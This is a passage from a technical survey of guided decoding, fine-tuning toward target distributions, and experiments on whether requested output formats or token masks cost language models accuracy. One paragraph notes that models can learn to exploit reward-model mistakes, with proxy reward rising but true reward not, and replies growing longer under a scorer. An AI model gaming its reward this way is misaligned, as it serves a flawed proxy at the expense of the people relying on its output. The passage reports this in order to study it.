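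In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) extend the idea from yes-or-no properties to any reward. Their scorer predicts the average reward the finished reply would get if the original model wrote the rest. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is this prediction and λ is the guidance weight. They prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence separately at each token. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-reply objective used in fine-tuning.

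Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Q♯* that to reach π\*, the decoder must multiply each token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over possible endings. Controlled Decoding instead uses the exponential of the average reward. In the earlier example, the model starts with token A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4) and gives a valid reply 10% of the time after A and 90% after B. At β = 0.2, the correct factors are 15.7 for A and 133.7 for B, which raise B's probability to 85%. Controlled Decoding with the equivalent weight, λ = 5, uses factors of 1.6 and 90.0, which raise it to 97%. As β shrinks further, the correct probability approaches 86% and Controlled Decoding's approaches 100%, so Controlled Decoding would lose the best valid replies if they started with A.

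Zhou and colleagues instead propose learning the whole distribution of rewards that can follow a piece of text, which makes the correct factor easy to compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method was more accurate than Controlled Decoding and had a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Their proof that the method converges to π\* assumes that the scorer can represent the true reward distribution.

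#### Errors on half-written text

Any scorer has to judge a reply before it is finished, and the first few words may reveal little. Mudgal and colleagues found their scorers noisy even on complete replies. The scorers picked the reply that people preferred from a pair about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

Small errors can also build up over a long reply. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that picks the letters a, b and c at random, under a constraint that forbids c. In the correct target distribution, a and b are equally likely. If the scorer overrates any text ending in a by 10%, the decoder picks a 52.4% of the time, which hardly matters for one letter. But the total variation distance between the resulting strings and the correct ones is about 0.06 for strings of 10 letters and about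 0.55 for strings of 1,000. In the paper's second example, the scorer's estimates lag one token behind, so every candidate for the next token gets the same score and the guidance has no effect.

The remedy lets the decoder delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it adds or deletes a token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so a later estimate can correct an earlier one. The finished replies provably converge to the target if every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and the check on the finished reply is exact. The required computation grows polynomially with length. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the proof guarantees only that typical replies from the target don't become too rare.

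Rohatgi and colleagues also tested backtracking with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the task of writing 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". A GPT-4o-mini judge rated the results more coherent than those from ordinary masking, but backtracking required more computation.

#### Too large a guidance weight

Developers often strengthen the guidance by raising the predicted chance of compliance to a power. In the example with A and B, a power of 1 gives B its correct share of 86%, and a power of 3 gives it 99.8%. Yang and Klein note that this adjustment is easy to make, but they chose not to use it because it departs from Bayes' rule.

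Token-by-token guidance can also move far from the original model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves an upper limit on the KL divergence for several such methods, including Controlled Decoding. The limit is the reply's maximum length times the largest possible reward, divided by β. If rewards run from zero to that maximum, the limit for the whole-reply optimum π\* is just the largest reward divided by β, because beyond that the KL penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. With a maximum length of 500 tokens, the first limit is 500 times the second, although actual divergence may be far below either.

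A single weight may also be wrong for parts of the same reply. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) study diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a reply over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The guidance they use exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. They trained a controller to choose the weight at each stage. For constraints on keywords, sentiment and length, it balanced control and quality better than any fixed weight they tried.

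### Fine-tuning: building the target into the weights

Korbak and colleagues describe guided decoding as a way to sample from π\*, and fine-tuning as a search for weights that bring the model's own distribution as close to π\* as possible.

Khalifa and colleagues train the model towards π\* directly. Their algorithm generates replies, weights each one by how much more probable it is under the target than under the current sampler, and trains the model to make the heavily weighted replies more likely. They tested it on GPT-2 with 17 constraints, including required words, topics and sentiment. After 30,000 training steps, average compliance was still rising and had not reached 100%. In a harder test, the model had to write only biographies of scientists and make half of them about women. The share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, and the share about women from 7.4% to 28.8%, so fine-tuning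 can fall well short of even a clear target.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained a model on the reward alone to write very positive text, it produced incoherent strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". A standard method with a KL penalty avoided this but wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in 4,418 of 10,000 samples.

The three-response example shows how a model can lose its good answers while training appears to succeed. At β = 0.2, the best possible score for J is 0.762. A model that always gives the empty response scores 1 − 0.2 × log(1/0.25) = 0.723, only 0.04 less. It complies perfectly, but it never gives the good compliant response, and mean quality drops from 3.1 to 2.0. This can happen because the KL divergence in J averages over the responses that the trained model still gives, so a response it no longer gives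 adds no term of its own. Khalifa and colleagues minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the target's responses and would become infinite if the model dropped the good one.

Training may also get stuck on a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model must write the path that reaches a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, so with five paths it is right a fifth of the time. Several popular training methods, including reinforcement learning, did no better. Controlled Decoding and the method of Zhou and colleagues both corrected this failure. The puzzle is artificial, and the result shows only that training can miss a solution that a learned scorer finds.

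Developers can also train a small model and use it to guide a large one. *Drift* (2025) describes a method that takes the difference between a small model's token scores before and after fine-tuning, divides it by β, and adds the result to the large model's scores. This avoids calculating Z, which would require a sum over every possible reply.

### Comparing the methods at equal KL

A method can raise its reward by moving further from the original model, so researchers compare the reward each method obtains at the same KL divergence from that model. A useful reference is best-of-K, which generates K replies and returns the one with the highest reward.

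In the three-response example with a hard constraint, the chance that at least one of four attempts complies is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If several comply, best-of-4 picks one at random, so the ratio of good to empty responses stays at one to five. Compliance, quality and KL divergence are almost exactly the same as in the row for β = 0.5. Any method that keeps the original ratios within the compliant and non-compliant groups must match the quality and KL divergence of a perfectly fine-tuned model with the same compliance rate, so the choice between them depends on how much computation each needs.

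With graded rewards, best-of-K only approximates π\*. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites a series of papers that analyse how close it comes. The usual set-up assumes independent samples from the original model and a reward for each complete reply. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) distinguishes the true reward from the proxy that a developer has, since a method may be close to the optimum for the proxy but far from the optimum for the true reward.

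Mudgal and colleagues compared guidance with fine-tuning in experiments on the smallest PaLM 2 model, which they trained with three methods including DPO. One form of guidance used their scorer to choose the best of several candidates for each short block of text. When the reward was the length of the reply, this blockwise method earned more reward than any of the trained models at the same KL divergence, and it matched best-of-50 with six candidates per block. When the goal was helpful and harmless replies, guidance on single tokens gave little improvement. The blockwise method helped substantially but didn't match best-of-K.

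These comparisons probably don't overstate how well decoding performs, because they used an upper estimate of the KL divergence for the blockwise method. But they leave out the extra compute decoding needs, since a fine-tuned model generates one reply while the decoding methods generate several candidates. Combining fine-tuning with blockwise decoding reduced this compute, because eight candidates per block from a DPO-trained model did about as well as 32 from the original model.

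### Improving the compliant answers

In the three-response example, a better scorer, a longer training run or more samples can bring the model closer to its target, but the target's mean quality at full compliance is still 3.0. A biased sampler might do better by luck, as masking did in the earlier example when the correct answer started with A. To improve quality reliably, a developer has to add information that changes the target.

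A better prompt or better training data changes p(y). Suppose that a few worked examples in the prompt raise the probability of the good compliant response from 0.05 to 0.20 and lower the probability of the empty one from 0.25 to 0.10. The model still complies only 30% of the time by itself, but mean quality at full compliance doubles to 6.0.

A reward for quality changes the other factor. Suppose the target keeps only compliant responses and multiplies each one's probability by exp(quality/2). The good response gains a factor of e³, or about 20, relative to the empty one, so the ratio of good to empty rises from 1:5 to about 4:1. Mean quality rises to 6.8 with full compliance and the same prompt. Either fine-tuning or guided decoding could aim at this target.

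The quality score has to be trustworthy, however. Korbak and colleagues warn that reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human preferences and that a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes. In two studies they cite, even human annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a finding that, at a given KL divergence, training with an explicit KL penalty achieved a higher proxy reward than training without one, but no higher true reward. Mudgal and colleagues saw a related problem when their scorer for helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer. They added a length penalty at decoding time, which restored the original length but lowered the guided replies' win rate.

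## Experiments on output formats: the request or the token mask?

When a model answers worse in JSON than in plain prose, the cause may be the request for JSON or the token mask that enforces it. Separating these causes requires an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed. The first large comparison changed both at once, which started a dispute over what its results meant.

### The first large comparison

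In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names; and Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks objects through a series of swaps to find where they end up. Each structured reply had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The results are averages over nine prompt wordings. A second language model extracted the final answer from each reply, so that untidy formatting would not count as a wrong answer.

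The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, for plain text, JSON requested in the prompt, and the "JSON mode" of the software that ran the model. In DDXPlus, a classification task, the model picks a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

| Model and task | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
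| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, DDXPlus | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally harm it more. They also found that JSON mode often helped with classification, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. Parsing failures may account for part of the harm, since 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse. But only 0.15% of Llama's JSON replies on Last Letter did, and its accuracy there still fell by 42 points.

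The order of the fields caused the worst scores. Every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo on Last Letter put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before reasoning. The choice of fields also mattered on GSM8K. When the prompt asked for JSON but didn't specify the fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 49% to 75%, almost as high as in plain text.

#### The reply from .txt

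Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells schema-constrained output and so has a commercial interest in the question. His main objection was that the prompts did not match. The plain-text prompt for Last Letter described the expected reply, whereas the JSON-mode prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. He also disputed the assumption that JSON mode works by masking. If he is right, the last column of the table may provide little evidence about masks, at least for the closed models.

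Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B. For Last Letter, he used the same prompt, which included a worked example in JSON, and changed only whether the token mask was applied. The model scored 73% without the mask and 77% with it. On GSM8K, it scored 77% with unstructured output and 78% with structured output. On Shuffled Objects, it scored 41% with unstructured output and 44% with structured output.

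These gains are small. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so four percentage points is six questions. Besides enforcing JSON, the mask required an answer of exactly four capital letters and capped the reasoning at 250 characters. The rerun is better evidence about the original prompt, because the same model scored about 8% in JSON mode with that prompt and 77% under a mask with a prompt that explained what to write.

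Kurt also rescored a set of Llama's plain-text replies from the original experiment. A strict search pattern found the correct answer in 35% of them, the second language model in 57%, and a few looser, hand-written patterns in 61%. The choice of parser alone changed the score by as much as 26 points.

#### A rerun on Gemini

An independent rerun, dylancastillo.co's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), traced Gemini's low scores to a software fault. Google's SDK sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Renaming the answer field "solution" put the reasoning first again. With that change and better prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93% on GSM8K and 81% on Last Letter with the schema enforced, compared with 48% and 1% in the original study.

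The one remaining loss was on Shuffled Objects, where the model scored 97% in plain text, 92% when the prompt contained the schema, and 86% when the provider's software enforced it. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 93%, 98% and 85%, in the same order. Masking may have caused this loss, but the schema was in the prompt in the second condition and in the software settings in the third, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

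### The same prompt with and without a mask

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the request from that of the mask on a larger scale. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing (WritingBench). The formats were JSON, XML (which puts content between named tags), Markdown (a light notation for headings and lists) and LaTeX (a typesetting language). The prompt described the format with a grammar, two worked examples or both, and the models answered each version with and without the mask.

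The scoring was lenient. If a reply did not parse, a fallback program searched it for the answer. For mathematics, a language model judged whether the reply matched the correct answer, because the original program missed correct answers inside markup. That change alone cut the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Averaged over the open models and the three reasoning tasks, accuracy was 61.5% with no format, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with the request and the mask. The request therefore lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points and the mask by another 1.6.

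Lee and colleagues also ran significance tests on all 72 combinations of open model, task and format, using the prompt that contained both the grammar and the examples, and found a significant effect in 39. The request alone produced the effect in 36 of these, while the other 3 showed it only under the mask. They conclude that the drop in performance comes mainly from the prompt, which limits how much a better sampling method could recover.

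The count makes the mask look more harmless than the averages do. It added to the loss in five of the six open models:

| Model | Accuracy with no format | Change with the request | Change with request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
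| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

The mask often added a large loss in mathematics. With JSON, it increased Qwen3 32B's loss from 6.8 points to 12.7 and SmolLM3's from 11.9 to 22.8. With XML, it increased Olmo 3.1 32B's from 4.1 to 12.0. A developer who needs formatted mathematics answers from one of these models has reason to worry about the mask as well as the prompt.

#### Why a request for a format costs accuracy

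Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and structured replies to the same questions. The structured reply was shorter in 71% of the pairs, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones least often when the two replies were about equally long, and more than 40% of the time when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. This suggests that requesting a format changes how much reasoning the model writes out, although a correlation with length can't prove that the missing text caused the errors.

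Describing the format more fully did not solve the problem. Grammars and worked examples in the prompt left most of the loss in place.

A format occasionally helped. On the logic puzzles, 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free-form replies were quick guesses with no reasoning, and a format with a required reasoning field prevented them. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form replies by filling in a table of answers before working through the clues, whereas JSON made it reason in order first.

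#### Writing quality

For the writing tasks, Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX without a token mask and had GPT-5.2 rate the results. To check whether the judge was only penalizing the markup, they also had the prose rated with the markup removed. Qwen3 32B, which scored 56.7 in free form, lost 6.8 points with the markup and 7.8 without it. GPT-5 nano lost 4.8 and 4.0 points. Both models therefore wrote worse prose when asked for LaTeX. For Qwen3 8B, removing the markup reduced the loss from 13.7 to 10.1 points, so about a quarter of that drop may reflect the judge's reaction to LaTeX.

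These results are useful because they don't depend on finding a short answer inside a long reply. They also show that the loss affects more than step-by-step calculation.

#### Closed models

Three of the four closed models gained on average when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. GPT-5 nano, an older model, lost 5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also gained with a JSON mask, averaging 1.6 and 4.3 points more than with free-form answers.

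Much of the improvement came from the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases each from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano in which the structured reply was right and the free-form one was wrong. Most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors, so the structured template seems to have helped these models keep track of the clues.

GPT-5.4 nano also produced the most severe failure under a mask. Its accuracy in mathematics was 88.9%, and fell by only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML. With an XML mask it fell by 59.4 points, to 29.5%, and with a LaTeX mask it fell by 28.7 points. Many replies contained a placeholder instead of the answer, such as a statement that the model would now solve the problem by algebra. They were 50 to 90 tokens long, compared with 130 to 200 without the mask. A JSON mask caused no similar drop, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same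 XML prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI optimised GPT-5.4 nano's structured output for JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

#### Formatting after the answer

If the model loses accuracy because it must reason and format at the same time, reasoning first and formatting afterwards should help. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the two-pass method, the model first answers in prose, from a prompt that doesn't mention the format, and a second call converts the answer to the required format. In the other method, "thinking" is switched on, and the model writes hidden reasoning before its formatted reply.

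The two-pass method was significantly more accurate than a single formatted reply in 42 of the 72 combinations and significantly less accurate in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking had a larger average gain of 9.2 points but was less dependable, raising accuracy in 43 combinations and lowering it in 11. For Qwen3 8B in mathematics, the average loss was 8 points with a single pass and 1 point with two.

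Only the second pass helped with writing, reducing Qwen3 32B's loss under LaTeX from 6.8 points to 0.5. With thinking on, the model still lost 8.4 points compared with its free-form writing in the same mode.

Two passes sometimes beat the free-form baseline, by 7 points for Qwen3 8B on the science questions. Converting an answer to another format should not make it more correct. The second call may have turned unfinished or ambiguous replies into clear answers, in which case part of the measured recovery comes from that and not from separating reasoning and formatting. The method also roughly doubles the number of tokens.

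### Matched prompts and a strict parser

In a later study, Nguyen and colleagues reported a more favourable result for masks. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same with and without the mask. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and used an eleventh, Qwen3 32B, to convert answers when a second step was needed. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a harder version of Last Letter with eight names, and problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition.

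They also divided constraints into three kinds:

- A format constraint enforces only the structure, such as a JSON object with an answer field that can hold any text.
- A validity constraint also blocks answers that cannot be right. A Last Letter answer must have exactly four letters, for example, and an AIME answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999.
- A reasoning constraint dictates part of the reasoning. In these experiments it forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step".

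The models either reasoned inside a JSON field, reasoned in prose and then wrote a JSON answer in the same reply, or reasoned in prose and left the conversion to Qwen3 32B. These are some of the accuracies on Last Letter, in per cent:

| Model and arrangement | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prose then JSON | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, prose then JSON | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
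| Qwen3.5 9B, prose then JSON | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning in JSON | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning in JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reasoning in JSON | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 |

The format constraint made a very large difference where models did not already write valid JSON, and none where they did. The validity constraint gave more consistent gains, the largest being 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B.

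The sample replies show how a rule about length can correct an answer. In one case the model had correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya", which was wrong. Under the validity constraint it couldn't stop after three letters, and it wrote "oyaa". In another case it put spaces between the letters, which a tolerant parser would have accepted, and the mask removed them. On GSM8K, most of the benefit came from formatting fixes like this, such as writing 28 instead of 28.00.

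The comparison is cleanest when Qwen3 32B converted the answers, because the reasoning was identical with and without the mask. In that setting, format and validity constraints together raised accuracy on Last Letter by 1.1 to 3.1 points. The gains depend on knowing something about the answer in advance, and many real tasks have no rule as informative as the one that the answer has exactly four letters.

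#### Forced reasoning and forbidden words

Forcing the opening phrase had mixed effects. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen3.5 2B's score by 2.5 points and Qwen3 1.7B's by 1.9, but changed the other five models' scores by less than a point. On the AIME problems, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, while Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 5.7 points, so neither change is firmly established. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that reasoning constraints are practical in general, since a developer would need to know beforehand which line of reasoning works.

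In a small test on film reviews, the mask conflicted with the prompt. The prompt asked four models to label each review "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask banned both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for filtering banned content, since the models still conveyed the right sentiment most of the time. The test also directly measures how much a word ban can reduce accuracy. Their no-harm proof doesn't apply because the mask excludes the requested label.

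### Why the studies disagree about the mask

Both studies found that the format a prompt requests can greatly affect accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B under a token mask scored 2% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned in prose first. They and Lee and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the prompt. But the mask usually added a small loss in one study, while accuracy with the mask was equal or higher in the other. Differences in scoring, sampling and which part of the reply was masked can explain this disagreement.

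Scoring probably matters most. Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as wrong if it does not match the requested format exactly. They reject even correct JSON if it is inside a Markdown code fence, the marks that models often put around code and that many programs strip automatically. When Gemma 2 9B reasoned inside JSON on GSM8K without a mask, only 0.2% of its replies parsed, and it scored zero. With the mask it scored 86.7%. The model could solve most of these problems without a mask, since it scored 82.9% when it reasoned in prose and then gave a JSON answer. A fallback extractor would probably have found many of the correct answers in the rejected replies, and the mask would then have improved the score much less.

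In the data from Lee and colleagues, whether the mask lowers or raises accuracy depends on the scoring. Without a mask, 39.3% of Olmo 3 7B's formatted replies were valid, and 64.2% contained the right answer in some form. With a mask, 91.2% were valid and 61.0% contained the right answer. Lenient scoring, which counts a right answer in any form, gives a loss of about 3 points. Strict scoring, which counts a right answer only in a valid reply, would accept at most 39.3% of the unmasked replies. It would accept at least 52.2% of the masked ones, even if the 8.8% that were invalid all contained the right answer, so the mask would give a gain of at least 12.9 points.

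The later study's decoding method also favoured the mask. Outside the AIME problems, Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding and scored invalid replies as zero. A mask that permits everything the parser accepts changes only the invalid greedy replies, so the design nearly guaranteed that the mask would not lower scores. Lee and colleagues sampled from the model's full probabilities, so their masks could also make some valid replies more common at the expense of others.

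Finally, the two studies masked different parts of the reply. In the single-pass tests without thinking, Lee and colleagues masked both the reasoning and the answer. In two of their three arrangements, Nguyen and colleagues masked only the final answer, the case their no-harm proof covers.

A mask is therefore most useful when the receiving software rejects anything but valid JSON, and it may lower scores by a few points when the parser is tolerant. When the output must follow the format and the task needs reasoning, the results of both studies support letting the model reason in prose and masking only the answer.

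### Larger schemas and stronger models

Both studies used simple formats, mostly with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested a much more demanding JSON schema, with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. A control prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose, which separates the cost of JSON from the cost of longer instructions. None of the runs in this comparison used a mask. The task was a set of 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection:

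| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown no loss in mathematics with the simple formats of Lee and colleagues. Whether a format lowers its score evidently depends on the schema and on the difficulty of the task, since the detailed JSON caused no loss on GSM8K. Much of Haiku's drop came from replies that reached the token limit before they were complete, which a developer can fix by raising the limit. GPT-4o mini's loss of 28 points persisted with four times as many tokens and no truncated replies.

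Fan explains the pattern by spare capacity, arguing that a model can handle the format as well as the task only if the task doesn't already push it near its limit. But Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate with the short prompt, so accuracy alone doesn't show which model has capacity to spare, and the explanation is hard to test without an independent measure. Fan also reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME problems when it had to use JSON. This difference of 7 problems out of 133 suggests that strong closed models may also lose accuracy, but it is too small to be conclusive.

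The way a provider enforces structure can matter as much as the schema. On the same hard problems, GPT-4o mini scored 60% in one free-text run and 51% in a JSON mode that required no particular fields, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Fan forced the model to reply with a function call, a message containing only the inputs for a piece of software, it wrote no reasoning before the call and scored 10%.

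Schemas in business software can be far larger than any of these. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on copying the contents of 35 PDF documents into JSON. For company financial reports, the schema had 369 fields, and no model produced a valid output. A schema for research papers had only 16 fields, but the lists of references ran to more than 100 entries, and just 39% of the outputs were valid. The length of the output therefore matters as well as the number of fields. Valid output could also be mostly wrong. In one type of document, 90% of outputs were valid but the pass rate for their contents was 12.5%. The benchmark has no free-form condition, so it shows that large schemas are hard but not how much of the difficulty comes from the format.

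Neither Lee and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested open models above 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the loss shrinks in the largest ones. It might, since the gap between reasoning inside JSON and reasoning in prose first was far smaller for Qwen3.5 27B than for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter under a mask. Qwen3.5 27B scored 93.3% when it reasoned inside JSON and 95.7% when it reasoned in prose first.

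It is also unclear why several closed models resist the loss. Lee and colleagues suggest training on structured output, broader training after the initial stage, or scale, but they cannot tell which explanation is right without access to the models. GPT-5.4 nano collapses under XML and LaTeX masks but not under JSON masks. This suggests format-specific training in at least that model, because general ability or scale should have helped with all three formats.

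## Experiments on small models and on reasoning before formatting

Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters are cheap to run, and the smallest fit on a phone or laptop. Developers often use them to fill in forms or call other software. A token mask makes their output follow the required format, but the contents may still be wrong.

### Valid JSON with wrong contents

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON. In another, a mask enforced a JSON object with nothing but an answer field. The mask raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%. The table shows how often the answers were right, in per cent:

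| Task | No mask, answer right in any form | No mask, answer right in valid JSON | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Tracking an object through swaps | 29.0 | 29.0 | 16.5 |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8 | 27.2 | 33.3 |
| All five tasks | 19.7 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The two tasks missing from the table, joining letters and choosing the inputs for a tool, were too hard for the models in both conditions.

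The mask made little difference to the share of replies that were both valid JSON and correct, which was 12.0% without it and 11.0% with it. But it changed how replies failed. Without the mask, 38.5% were invalid, so a program could have rejected them and tried again, and 49.5% were valid but wrong. With the mask, 88.9% were valid but wrong, and a program could not have detected the errors from the format. Among valid replies, about 20% were correct without the mask and 11% with it.

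The effect differed between models. Answer accuracy fell by 20.0 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 11.9 for the 0.5B version, while SmolLM2 1.7B improved because it produced so little usable JSON on its own. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the problem persists at that size. Much of the arithmetic loss probably came from the schema, which left no room for intermediate steps.

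That explanation doesn't fit Ray's most striking result. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries, a task that mostly requires copying. Every entry was valid both with and without the mask, but the share with the right contents fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, only the length of the meeting was wrong. For example, the model entered a 30-minute meeting with Leo as 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

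Ray attributes the drop to the mask, but the no-harm proof by Nguyen and colleagues rules that out if both conditions used the same prompt and sampling settings and the mask permitted every valid entry. Either the conditions differed in some other way, or the software blocked some valid entries, perhaps by accepting only one order of fields. A software cause is plausible because SmolLM2's accuracy in the main experiment depended on which of two serving programs applied the mask.

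#### Errors that remain when every reply is valid

Masking did much better in Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. The study covered five models and 14 tasks, such as writing JSON to a schema, calling functions and copying details from a receipt. Each model did each task once without a mask and once with each of two masking programs, Outlines and XGrammar. Both programs made every reply valid. Content scores run from 0 to 1:

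| Model | Valid without mask | Content score without mask | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The masked 1B model beat the unmasked 3B model, but the 3B model gained about as much from its own mask. With only 14 replies per condition, a single failure changes the validity rate by 7 points. Judging by the averages, an invalid reply seems to have scored zero even if its contents were right. On the receipt task, for instance, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text instead of numbers. The mask corrected the type and raised their scores from 0 to 1, although a person could have read the original prices.

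On a task that required a web search followed by an email, Qwen3 0.6B called only the search function, with or without a mask. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete reply passed. A stricter schema could require two calls, but the developer would have to know the right number in advance. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the required inputs were present, not what they contained.

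Most of Chavan's tasks involve copying and arranging information, whereas Ray's main experiment required calculation in a format that had no space for it. This probably explains most of the difference between their results, except on the calendar test.

Masking can also hurt larger models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of JSON and an alternative notation, masking helped weaker models but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a very large open model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. The model reached 100% after rounds of repair, so the format did allow the correct answers.

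#### Token probabilities and worked examples

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, looked for the cause of such losses in the token probabilities. They tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tasks including SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in a given passage. All six instruction-tuned models scored 2 to 11 points lower with a JSON mask than in free text. The other five were base models, which have learned only to continue text. On SQuAD, two of these scored higher with the mask and three scored 17 to 34 points lower, although Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from a mask.

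The scoring may exaggerate these losses. A reply counted as right if it contained the correct phrase anywhere within 64 tokens, which gave a wordy free-text reply more chances to match than a short JSON field. The prompts also differed between the two conditions.

For questions that a model answered correctly in free text but incorrectly in JSON, Schall and de Melo found that the first answer token had a lower probability in JSON. They infer that the mask forces models away from the natural phrases they would otherwise generate. But once the model has opened the quotation marks of the answer field, the mask permits almost any text, including "The answer is". The lower probability at that point may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about what belonged in the field, rather than the mask blocking more likely words.

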